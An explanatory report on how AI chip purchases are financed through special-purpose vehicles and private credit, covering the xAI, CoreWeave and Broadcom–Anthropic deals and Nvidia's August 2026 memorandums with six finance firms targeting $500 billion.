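# How the Nvidia-Backed Compute Financing Platforms of August 2026 Are Structured

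## How borrowing against AI chips works

Compute financing means raising money to buy the chips, servers and networking equipment that run AI models. Usually a company borrows most of the price, and its lenders rely on the equipment, and on customers who have agreed to pay to use it, for repayment. On 10 August 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, signed memorandums of understanding with six finance firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. These preliminary agreements state aims and may never become binding contracts. Each firm would set up a platform, an independent arrangement for funding Nvidia's systems with outside money. The platforms would expand an existing kind of lending, and together the six firms aim to raise more than $500 billion for Nvidia's customers. Few details were available, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could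 add fresh fuel — and risk*.

### Who can borrow cheaply

The largest technology companies can buy chips without any special arrangement. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, long paid for equipment with cash from their other businesses. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, found that the five had historically carried much less debt than other American firms (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026).

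AI has strained that habit. Axios put the group's expected spending at roughly $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, and the companies now cover part of it by selling bonds. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays interest on set dates and repays the full sum at the end. The holder of an ordinary corporate bond has a claim on the company as a whole, not on any particular building or machine. According to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them due in more than five years. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

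Investors have bought this debt readily, largely because of the issuers' credit ratings. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale that runs down from AAA. Anything from BBB- upward counts as investment grade; debt below that line is speculative, or high-yield. Most of the hyperscalers sit near the top, at AA- or above, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of July. The line matters for more than the interest rate. Insurers hold a great deal of the world's long-term savings, and they mostly cannot buy debt rated below investment grade, as Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay from a venture-capital firm, points out. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

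AI labs, which develop the models, and AI clouds, which rent out computing power, are often in a much weaker position. Many spend far more than they earn, and the newer specialist AI clouds, known as neoclouds, may have only a few years of accounts to show a lender. If a lender has only such a company's general promise to repay, it is relying on profits that may never arrive, so it charges a higher interest rate.

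SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and advice to lenders in this market, reported in July that five-year bonds of CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, yielded about 10% a year, compared with about 5% for Meta's (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*). Yet CoreWeave had paid only 5.9% on part of a large loan whose repayments were backed by Meta's commitment. The difference of about four percentage points between CoreWeave's two rates can decide whether a project is worth doing. In SemiAnalysis's model of an AI cloud, a rise in borrowing costs from 5.62% to 10% cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. The firm expects smaller companies with shorter records to pay more than CoreWeave on unsecured debt.

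CoreWeave got the lower rate by offering collateral, meaning assets or contract rights that lenders can take if the borrower does not pay. Loans are called secured if they have collateral and unsecured if they don't. In chip lending, the collateral normally includes the machines and the right to collect what customers owe for using them.

### The special-purpose vehicle

Lenders want that collateral kept apart from everything else the borrower owns and owes, so they usually lend to a special-purpose vehicle, a company created only to own particular assets and owe the debt secured on them. If the AI company behind the vehicle or renting from it goes bankrupt, that company's other creditors should have no claim on the vehicle's machines.

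The vehicle starts with equity, which is money from its owners. They might be investment funds, the AI cloud company that wants the chips, or both. The owners get whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so their money absorbs the first losses.

Next the vehicle borrows, commonly through a private placement, which is a sale of debt directly to a small number of institutions. Nishball and colleagues put the usual loan-to-value ratio for AI chips at 70–80%, so lenders supply $70 to $80 of every $100 of equipment and the owners supply the rest. The debt may also come in layers. Senior lenders are paid first and accept a lower interest rate, while junior lenders take losses before them and earn more. In *AI chip financing*, written the week after Nvidia's announcement, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects such layers in the new platforms, because layering lets a cautious insurer and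 a risk-seeking fund invest in the same machines.

After raising equity and debt, the vehicle buys the systems and leases them to a user for a fixed number of years. In some deals it instead sells computing capacity under an offtake agreement, a contract that commits a customer to pay for capacity over a set period, most often five years. Lenders prefer take-or-pay agreements, under which the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. A deal can also combine a lease with an offtake agreement, with an AI cloud leasing systems from the vehicle and selling the capacity to an AI lab. The vehicle then depends on the AI cloud for rent, and the cloud's ability to pay depends on the lab.

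The payments go into an account that the lenders monitor or control. The money covers the vehicle's running costs first, then interest, then an instalment of principal, and the owners receive the rest. By the end of the lease, the vehicle should have repaid most or all of its debt, and it still owns the machines, which it can lease again, sell or scrap. Their residual value is the amount they fetch at that point.

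How much the lenders can recover if the deal fails depends on recourse, their right to pursue someone other than the vehicle. In a non-recourse loan, they can take only the vehicle's machines and contracts. With full recourse, they can also demand the shortfall from the parent company. Many deals fall between the two, with a parent or a customer guaranteeing some of the payments, and a chip supplier can also provide a guarantee. A backstop is any promise by the supplier to cover part of the lenders' losses. One form, residual-value support, covers part of the loss if the machines turn out to be worth less than expected.

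Strong companies such as hyperscalers also use these vehicles, mainly to keep debt off their balance sheets, whereas a neocloud may have no other way to borrow at an affordable rate. The law firm Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* explains that the vehicle's debt does not appear on the AI company's balance sheet if the company neither controls the vehicle's management nor holds decisive voting rights. The company takes on years of lease payments instead of making a large purchase with a large loan. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", since the obligation closely resembles debt regardless of where it is recorded.

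Much of the lending is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until they fall due, rather than bonds sold to the public. This suits an unusual asset because the parties can tailor the terms to a particular cluster of machines and customer, and can change them later without consulting thousands of bondholders. Aldasoro and colleagues counted over $200 billion of private credit outstanding to AI-related companies in January 2026, almost 8% of all private credit, up from less than 1%. They also found that these borrowers paid about the same margin over benchmark interest rates as borrowers in other industries, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. They suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much from AI.

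Private credit has grown partly because regulators tightened the rules on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warns that private credit remains untested in a prolonged downturn. Banks also provide credit lines to many of the vehicles.

### The two questions lenders ask

Before lending to a vehicle, a lender has to judge whether the user will keep paying and what the systems would be worth if the payments stopped.

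Lenders rely mostly on the customer's finances. Data Gravity lists CoreWeave loans that rely on weaker customers as well as hyperscalers. Nishball and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that lenders required an offtake agreement or a guarantee from an investment-grade hyperscaler, but that claim was too absolute, or soon became so. With a hyperscaler as the customer, CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. With weaker customers, it paid 4.5 to 5.5 points above for broadly the same hardware. The gap should have been far smaller if lenders had been relying mainly on the chips' resale value.

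Lenders then test whether the payments are large enough to cover the debt. The standard measure is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. At 1.0, the project has just enough cash to pay. For loans with an Nvidia backstop, banks look for a ratio of at least 1.3 in the pessimistic case where the project earns only what Nvidia has guaranteed, according to Nishball and colleagues. At 1.3, cash could fall by about 23% before the vehicle missed a payment.

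Even with a creditworthy customer and a healthy ratio, a lender's protection depends on the wording of the contract. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the "Infra" in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Nvidia plan, warns that a long contract is little protection if the customer can easily end it. Lenders also need the right to take over the contracts and bring in a new operator, so that a working cluster keeps earning if the company running it fails. The rating agency KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* (July 2026) similarly argues that credit quality depends less on the hardware alone than on how durable the cash flow is.

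The second question arises only if the first has gone badly, and it is harder to answer. A machine can run perfectly and still be almost worthless as collateral. For KBRA (2026), the central issue is whether customers would keep using the capacity at an attractive price after the original contract ends. The agency distinguishes a chip's useful life, the years it functions, from its economic life, the years someone will pay enough for it.

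A cluster of thousands of chips is harder for a lender to take over than an office building, where it can hire a manager and collect the rent. The chips need constant repair and tuning, and McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that a cluster's value depends on how well it has been running and whether the staff who know it are still there. Lenders can see little of this from outside. They may do better to find a new customer for the cluster where it stands than to sell it for parts, but that requires the site, power supply and software to remain available.

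The two risks also tend to occur together. An AI cloud is most likely to lose its customers when demand for computing is weak, which is also when a lender would get the least for used chips. Data Gravity argues that, across the whole market, prepayments, loans and guarantees spread losses among many companies, but all of them depend on demand for AI staying strong. A lender that treats the customer's contract and the machines as independent protections therefore overestimates how well it is protected.

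Lenders protect themselves mainly by getting their money back early. In a fully amortizing loan, the borrower repays all of the principal in instalments over the life of the loan, leaving no large sum due at the end. According to the credit-market news service 9fin, investors liked this feature in CoreWeave's loans because their biggest concern was what the chips would later be worth. Chip loans currently run for three to five years, according to Pinsent Masons. If the customer pays throughout, the lender does not have to rely on the chips' resale value.

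### Why chips are not like buildings or power lines

The Nvidia plan draws on project finance, which lenders have long used for power plants, toll roads and airports. A separate company takes on the debt and repays it from the project's income. But Gul (2026), in *AI's future runs through credit desks*, notes that energy facilities last for decades and usually meet foreseeable demand, while chips are short-lived and demand for AI is hard to predict.

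AI chips lose value far more from competition with newer chips than from wear. Each generation does more computing for each unit of electricity. Once enough new machines are running, the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall, and owners of older machines have to match it. Their machines still use as much power as before, so their margins shrink. If the price drops below the cost of electricity and upkeep, they lose money by running the machines. This can happen within the life of a loan. Power lines don't carry the same risk, since a better line built elsewhere does not reduce what the old one can carry or, usually, what its users must pay.

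KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* observes that a well-located data center building with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, while the chips inside lose their economic relevance much faster. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that computing equipment makes up about three quarters of the spending on a new data center and the structure makes up the rest. The Bank of England adds that the building also loses value if it cannot support the latest chips.

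Up to mid-2026, most of the debt raised for AI had paid for buildings and facilities, and it tended to run for more than ten years, as the largest groups of bond investors prefer. Chips, however, have lifecycles that the Bank of England describes as "short and uncertain", and a loan short enough to match them is shorter than most credit investors want. A longer loan would attract more money but could leave lenders holding debt on chips that are no longer profitable to run. The Bank cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips for training and running AI models may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years.

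How fast the chips lose value is disputed. In July 2026, the Bank of England found mixed evidence. Shortages and strong demand for older chips pointed to longer lives, while rapid innovation pointed to shorter ones. Nvidia is optimistic, but banks and investors seem to value the chips less highly than it does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). A lower valuation reduces how much a vehicle can borrow against the same chips.

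## The chip-financing deals that came first, 2025 to July 2026

Investors lent against chips despite doubts about their resale value. Each of the large deals before Nvidia's August plan gave lenders some other protection. The investors behind xAI's chips put up much of the price themselves, CoreWeave pledged a contract with Meta, and Broadcom promised to cover most of any loss on machines leased to Anthropic.

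### xAI's chip vehicle

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was close to raising about $20 billion through a special-purpose vehicle. About $7.5 billion would be equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion would be debt. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2, xAI's data center project in Memphis, and rent them to xAI for five years. Lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI as a whole.

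As a part-owner, Nvidia would be among the first to lose money if the deal failed, but it could lose only what it had put in. The lenders' main protection was the size of the equity. They would supply at most $62.50 of every $100, compared with the usual $70 to $80, so the chips could lose more than a third of their price and a sale would still repay the lenders in full.

The first part to close was much smaller. In January 2026 Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The fund was spending $5.4 billion on equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, to lease to an xAI subsidiary, and Nvidia was one of its main investors. In February The Information reported that Apollo was close to lending about $3.4 billion to a second vehicle for xAI. Together the two loans would come to a little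 over half the debt in the October plan. xAI separately raised $20 billion in January by selling its own shares.

The closed deal showed that private investors would buy chips and lease them to an AI lab with heavy losses. The financing was expensive because equity investors expect a higher return than lenders, and the rent has to provide it. Equity investors supplied about a third of the money in the January deal. It remained unclear whether a lab without a hyperscaler's finances could raise several times as much with a smaller share of equity.

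### CoreWeave's investment-grade loan

On 31 March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan, which it described as the first investment-grade, non-recourse loan secured on computing equipment and a customer contract. The customer was Meta. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on one part of the loan.

The investment-grade rating allowed insurers to invest in the loan. The rating depended mainly on Meta's obligation to pay and little on CoreWeave's finances, because the lenders could not pursue CoreWeave for a shortfall.

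The loan was a poor test of chips as collateral because Meta was paying, so the lenders hardly needed to estimate what used chips would sell for. It was also hard for others to copy. An AI cloud that rents to a hyperscaler can pledge the hyperscaler's contract, but an AI lab that wants computing power for its own models can offer only its own promise to pay. In the case of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company supplying the chips made the stronger promise.

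### The $35 billion vehicle for Anthropic

Broadcom designs custom AI chips for large customers. These include the tensor processing units (TPUs) it produces with Google. By 8 May 2026, Broadcom was in talks with Apollo, Blackstone and other lenders to raise roughly $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the money would help Broadcom develop chips. The final deal instead paid for racks, cabinets of chips and networking equipment ready to install in a data center.

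Broadcom (2026) announced the deal on 9 June as the first transaction of a larger program, the AI XPV Platform, with Apollo and Blackstone as its first anchor investors. The $35 billion would pay for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic, at sites based on the AI cloud Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. AI companies measure large data centers by the electricity they can draw. The program is meant to supply more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 to labs including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first deal covers about a twentieth of that. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion.

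Atlas SP Partners, a structured-finance business owned by Apollo, set up a special-purpose vehicle to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), a notice from Apollo's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, describes committed capital that investors pay out over several years. Anthropic could therefore count on the funding before the racks existed.

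Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, and The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* give the same three layers of debt. The equity figure comes from the *Financial Times*, as cited in 李's Chinese news report *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*.

| Layer | Amount | Return to investors | Main buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
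| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Investors in asset-backed debt | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors in junior debt | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP | No |

Quartz reports the B notes selling at full price, while The Paypers and 李 report a discount of one or two cents on the dollar, or at most $90 million.

The most unusual part is the equity, which made up about 2% of the money, compared with roughly a third in xAI's January deal and the 20–30% that is normal for chip loans. Yet both senior layers received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to 李. With so little of the owners' money at risk, the ratings depended on Broadcom's promise, which also made the debt cheaper. If the A2 notes had carried the same rate as the B notes, the vehicle would have paid about $660 million more in interest each year, though part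 of that difference is because the B notes are repaid only after $30 billion of senior debt.

Apollo led the financing, its Atlas business owned the vehicle, and its insurance company, Athene, bought some of the A2 notes. Because Apollo was on several sides of the transaction, the prices might not have been ones that independent investors would accept. Quartz reported that other investors took about half of the debt, which is the best evidence that the prices were acceptable to them.

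### What Broadcom promised

If Anthropic stops paying and the vehicle sells the racks, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the sale proceeds and 85% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. This is a form of residual-value support.

Suppose Anthropic defaults with $20 billion left to pay, and the vehicle still owes its senior lenders 85% of that, or $17 billion. Before sale costs, the outcome depends on the price of the racks as follows.

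| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive | Left for B notes and equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $14 billion | $17 billion | Nothing |
| $9 billion | $8 billion | $17 billion | Nothing |
| $17 billion | Nothing | $17 billion | Nothing |
| $19 billion | Nothing | $17 billion | $2 billion |

The 85% figure was probably chosen to match the senior notes' share of the financing, $30 billion of the $35.3 billion raised. If the debt and the lease balance shrink at the same pace, the senior lenders get all their principal back at any resale price, provided that Broadcom can pay, so they were in effect lending to Broadcom. The B noteholders and Atlas took the risk on the chips' resale price. They start to lose money when the racks sell for less than the lease balance, and they lose everything if the price is 15% below it.

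Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to American regulators, sets out the limits of the promise but does not give the 85% formula. On 8 June Broadcom arranged for Apollo to take on the rack purchase agreements and the related leases. It also signed a backstop covering the customer's lease obligations over five-year terms. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks go into service and falls as the customer pays, up to a maximum of $29 billion. That is 85% of about $34 billion, and $34 billion is slightly less than the whole financing. One likely reason is that Anthropic will have paid some rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive.

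The Paypers describes the backstop more narrowly, as cover for interest payments. That is implausible because Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion, while interest on $30 billion at 5.75% comes to less than $9 billion over five years, even if the vehicle repays no principal in that time. The larger figure makes sense only if Broadcom is also covering principal.

After a default, Broadcom can sell the racks or take over the lease, and it expects either step to reduce its exposure. Taking over the lease would keep the racks running in place while Broadcom looked for another user. Broadcom is better placed than most lenders to find one because it designed the chips and knows the companies that buy them. But its custom chips suit fewer customers than Nvidia's, so there might be few candidates.

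Broadcom's report refers only to "a customer", although the June announcements name Anthropic. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, matches the customer to Anthropic by the Broadcom-designed racks and the five-year leases. It does not settle whether the name was left out because of a confidentiality agreement or ordinary practice, and notes that CoreWeave's reports call its largest customer "Customer A".

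### How good is Broadcom's promise?

The senior lenders depend on Broadcom, so its finances matter more to them than the price of chips. On 3 May 2026, Broadcom had $66.7 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash, less than the $29 billion maximum it might owe. Its operations had generated $18.8 billion of cash in six months, and at that rate it could cover the maximum in a little over nine months. It would probably have to pay less than that, since the racks would be worth something.

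However, those figures come from a boom, and Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump. Five customers accounted for about 45% of Broadcom's revenue, so losing one could hurt sales just as the backstop came due. Broadcom also had $128 billion of purchase commitments that it could not cancel without penalty, nearly all due in 2027 and 2028. It had about $165 billion of firm orders to set against these commitments, but those orders are worth less if the customers cannot pay. Broadcom warned in its list of risks that backstops could increase its fixed obligations and weaken its finances.

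Broadcom still had a clear reason to guarantee a customer that a bank might turn down. It profits from selling the racks, while a bank would earn only interest or a fee for taking the same risk. Broadcom's gross margin was 69% across the whole business, though lower on chips than on software. The vehicle pays for the racks when it buys them, so Broadcom does not have to wait five years for Anthropic's rent.

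The deal showed that a chip supplier could turn an AI lab's lease into investment-grade debt on a large scale, with almost no equity. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called it the first of many. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion successor, also for Anthropic. But the June deal gave little evidence that large investors trusted chips as collateral. Only $5.3 billion of the financing lacked Broadcom's protection, and the investors who provided it were relying first on Anthropic's rent. The backstop was also untested in a default, because the first racks weren't due until mid-2026.

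### Nvidia's offer to AI clouds

In July 2026, reports described an offer from Nvidia to support the credit of AI clouds, making it easier for them to borrow, in return for a share of their revenue. Unlike Broadcom, which had backed one well-known lab in one transaction, Nvidia aimed its offer at a group of borrowers. The group included young companies, few of which could pledge a contract like CoreWeave's with Meta.

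The two promises also protect lenders at different stages. Broadcom's 85% formula applies after a default, once the racks have a sale price. In the Nvidia-backed loans that Nishball and colleagues described that month, Nvidia guarantees the project a minimum income. The vehicle could then keep paying its lenders without selling any chips while the AI cloud looked for new customers.

Nvidia's share of revenue compensates it for taking this risk but does little to offset the losses if the guarantees are called. The share brings in the most when demand for computing is strong and the guarantees cost nothing. In a slump, the revenue share shrinks, the guarantees fall due and Nvidia sells fewer chips, all at the same time. This is a common objection to circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees the customers who buy its products.

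The revenue share could also matter to lenders, because if Nvidia took its portion before the vehicle paid interest and principal, less would be left to cover the debt. If Nvidia were paid after the lenders, its share would come out of the owners' profits, and an AI cloud with thin margins might find the support expensive. In SemiAnalysis's model, cheaper borrowing adds 9.4 percentage points to an AI cloud's pre-tax margin, so the cloud would gain only if Nvidia took less than about 9% of its revenue.

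## What Nvidia and the six firms signed on 10 August 2026

Nvidia made its July offer to AI clouds. It had also been looking for outside lenders to fund Nvidia systems for AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. After months of talks, no deal had been signed, but on 10 August Nvidia announced the effort with the backing of six finance firms and a target of more than $500 billion.

### From slow talks to a public announcement

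Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo did the early work, spending months drawing up debt deals to help AI developers buy Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives. The deals were complex, and progress was slow. The article relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

In June, Broadcom announced its $35 billion vehicle for Anthropic, with Apollo and Blackstone as anchor investors. Two of the three firms working with Nvidia had therefore finished a deal for a rival of Nvidia's first. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was "irate". According to its unnamed sources, Huang had been discussing a similar program, thought it was moving too slowly, and summoned several leading financiers to California.

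Nvidia then added KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield. It told the original three firms about the newcomers only days before the announcement, according to Advisor Perspectives. Nvidia may have been talking to the newcomers for longer, and all of them already had ties to it. Nvidia was a founding investor in KKR's Helix Digital Infrastructure and supported a data center investment partnership that BlackRock helped form. Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called Nvidia "our strategic partner".

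Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had approached only six firms and none had refused, according to Brush, King and Gillespie's *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (2026). The group was less settled than his account makes it sound, though the account may well be true.

Huang had reasons to make the announcement before a deal was finished. Investors wanted to know whether AI startups could keep paying for chips, and Nvidia needs the startups' orders because many hyperscalers are trying to design their own chips. One person involved described the announcement as a debt shopfront, meant to advertise to customers and reassure worried investors. The same person thought it could hurt the reputations of Nvidia and its partners if the deals went wrong or never happened. Broadcom took less of a risk because it already had its $35 billion when it announced its program.

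Huang may at first have wanted twice as much. 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, puts the original goal at $1 trillion. It appeared within hours of the *Journal*'s article, under a translation of the same headline, so the figure probably comes from the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. It fits the account in Pitcher and colleagues that Huang wanted a bigger deal after Broadcom's. Unlike $500 billion, $1 trillion would also have exceeded the $700 billion that Broadcom's whole program might cost. But the figure is not attributed to any named person, and the joint announcement does not mention it. Even if it is right, it is unclear whether the firms talked Huang down or Nvidia chose the smaller number itself.

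### Six memorandums, no contracts

Nvidia and the six firms signed six memorandums of understanding, not financing contracts. In a joint press release, Nvidia (2026) wrote that the memorandums "aim to establish" the platforms and that the partnerships "remain subject to execution of the final agreements". The headline omits this condition and uses the phrase "partners with", but in the legal notes at the end, BlackRock and Blackstone both call the arrangement a "potential strategic partnership".

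The memorandums are only a few pages long, according to 金融界. They reportedly set out the financing target, the range of possible customers and the principle that Nvidia would decide project by project whether to guarantee some of the credit. The firms did not promise to raise any money, and Nvidia's own documents support the point that the target is not binding. The page count comes only from 金融界.

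The plainest of these documents is Nvidia's quarterly report to American regulators, filed on 26 August. Nvidia (2026) warned in both its account of recent developments and its risk factors that the memorandums and other preliminary arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements".

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, sounded more certain that same day, telling analysts on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the platforms "will raise over $500 billion of third-party capital". But in the results it published that day, Nvidia again described the partnerships as "subject to definitive agreements". The written versions are the better guide to what the firms owe, because Kress was forecasting what the platforms would do once they existed.

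The quarterly report gives more detail about a contract Nvidia has signed than about the platforms. In August, Nvidia guaranteed part of the payments on OpenAI's leases at a data center campus in Ohio. The report states the maximum Nvidia could owe ($105 billion), the length of the leases (20 years) and the events that would end the guarantees. It gives no maximum, term or named project for the platforms.

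Memorandums sometimes include a few binding clauses, such as on confidentiality or good-faith negotiation, but it is unclear from the announcement whether these do. The firms have also publicly backed a target, so abandoning it would be embarrassing. On the available evidence, though, a firm that withdrew would not owe Nvidia or its customers any financing.

### What the $500 billion counts

Nvidia said the platforms would "mobilize" the $500 billion, which can mean arranging other people's money as well as investing their own. "Mobilize" is a weaker term than "commit", but press reports called the sum a pledge or a commitment.

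In a blog post about the plan, Nvidia said the figure is the total for all the platforms over time. It is not a single fund, a commitment to one customer or Nvidia revenue. Money that a platform raises becomes Nvidia revenue only when someone spends it on Nvidia's products.

The total was based on deals the parties had discussed and forecasts of near-term demand, not on signed deals alone, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Advisor Perspectives, where Bloomberg's reporters called it "a round figure with no obvious provenance". Brush and colleagues reported that executives also indicated many deals already in the works would count toward the target.

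The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much extra money the agreement would bring. If one of the firms was already going to lend $20 billion to an Nvidia customer, counting that loan would bring the group $20 billion closer to its target without letting the customer buy any more chips.

The $500 billion target also has no deadline, though one unnamed person expected deals to start reaching the market within months. The money would transform the market for Nvidia's systems only if it were raised quickly. Over two years, the platforms would raise $62.5 billion a quarter, or about 70% of the $89 billion in revenue that Nvidia's data center business had in the quarter that ended on 26 July. Over ten years, they would raise $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 14% of that revenue.

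The sum is more than twice the private credit to AI-related companies that Aldasoro and colleagues counted in January 2026.

### What "independent" means

Nvidia calls the platforms independent and expects the firms to "independently underwrite" the projects, which means assessing the risk of each project and deciding whether to finance it and on what terms. According to Nvidia, each firm will assess for itself the customer, the demand for computing, how heavily the systems will be used, the cash flow and the residual value. A firm could therefore turn down a project that Nvidia wanted to go ahead. Huang told CNBC that all the money would be third-party capital, meaning it would come from neither Nvidia nor the customer using the systems.

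Nvidia presents this as an answer to the complaint about circular financing. The money would come from outside investors, who would bear most of the loss if a project failed, so they would have good reason to check that the demand exists.

Nvidia's lack of a vote in the firms' lending decisions only partly answers concerns about circular financing. Axios reported that analysts at UBS Global Wealth Management thought the plan raised further questions about such financing. Nvidia may offer residual-value support for up to 25% of some projects, and a lender with a guarantee has less reason to be strict. Nvidia would also choose which projects to support, so it could influence which ones go ahead.

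Several of the firms also already invest alongside Nvidia, and some expect to earn fees for arranging the debt. A firm that sells a loan to other investors can keep its fee even if the borrower later defaults. Firms need to keep selling to the same investors, which gives them some reason to lend carefully, but this protection works slowly because a bad loan may take years to fail.

Even six careful assessments could all be wrong at once, because every platform would depend on demand for AI computing and on the resale value of one company's systems.

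### The terms nobody disclosed

The parties deliberately left the announcement vague, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Executives from all six firms joined Huang on CNBC for more than half an hour and added few details.

| Term | What was known in August | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nvidia referred to "platforms" and "dedicated pools of capital". Unnamed sources expected special-purpose vehicles to issue bonds. | It determines what investors own and whom they can pursue for losses. |
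| Amount per firm | Only the combined target. An equal split would be about $83 billion each. | Without separate targets, nobody can tell which firm has fallen short. |
| Fees | Some firms expected to earn them, at rates not disclosed. | Fees raise the customer's costs or reduce the investors' return. |
| Order of payment | Nothing | It determines who takes the first losses, and whether Nvidia could recover money it had paid under a guarantee before other creditors received theirs. |
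| Exclusivity | Nothing | It determines whether the firms can fund rival chips and whether Nvidia can bring in other lenders. |

Investors cannot price the debt without knowing the order of payment. In Broadcom's deal, the unprotected B notes paid 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, although the racks and the customer were the same. Nvidia promised its customers "attractive rates", but the parties had yet to settle the terms that would determine whether lenders could offer them.

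Some indirect evidence suggests that the arrangement was not exclusive. According to Advisor Perspectives, JPMorgan Chase was discussing how it could take part, so the group was probably not closed. Blackstone had already sounded out investors about another Broadcom transaction, worth more than $30 billion, and in October it was one of the firms that announced the $63 billion successor to Broadcom's first deal. Whatever its memorandum with Nvidia contains, Blackstone evidently did not treat it as a promise to finance only Nvidia's systems.

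### How the markets reacted

The *Financial Times* reported the talks on 10 August, before the formal announcement. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% that afternoon, according to Binnie and Babu's *Nvidia, Wall Street firms partner on US$500 billion AI financing venture*, a Reuters report. Debt investors were also uneasy because they could not tell how much of the new borrowing Nvidia might be responsible for. Their concern eased when Huang said Nvidia would support at most 25% of an opportunity and assess each project separately.

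Two days later, Axios described Nvidia's shares as flat after the news. Shares in KKR, Apollo and Blackstone had risen, as had those of memory-chip makers and companies associated with construction. Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon had fallen. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought the plan would work. The finance firms would gain business, Broadcom would face a rival whose customers had more money, and the hyperscalers would lose part of their advantage in borrowing cheaply. But share prices move for many reasons, and a few days of trading are weak evidence of whether the platforms would ever lend.

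Other lenders also wanted to show that they were funding AI. Minutes after Nvidia's announcement, Morgan Stanley launched a framework to facilitate $1.5 trillion of funding for American innovation and national security, with AI and advanced computing at the top of its list.

Analysts disagreed about how the plan would affect Nvidia. CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald thought Nvidia saw it as another way to keep customers from turning to competitors' chips. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management told Brush and colleagues that Nvidia had in effect made its product cheaper without really cutting prices, but that future demand would become more sensitive to credit conditions. That risk would remain even if every firm assessed its projects completely independently, because customers who rely on borrowed money have to stop buying when lenders pull back.

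## Whose money it is and how it would be raised

The six firms would arrange the money for the platforms, but most of it would belong to their clients. These are mainly insurers, pension funds, individual savers and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments. Executives at the firms were still asking clients about their appetite for the debt in the week of the announcement, according to Advisor Perspectives.

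### Who would bear the losses

In *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), Axios expected many of the firms to divide the deals among their own business units. A firm might place part of a loan in its credit funds and part with an insurer it owns. That choice determines who loses money if the borrower defaults. If a credit fund holds the loan, the fund's clients take the loss, and the firm mainly loses future fees. If the insurer holds it, the loss first reduces the insurer's capital, which belongs to the firm's shareholders, and policyholders are at risk only if that capital runs out.

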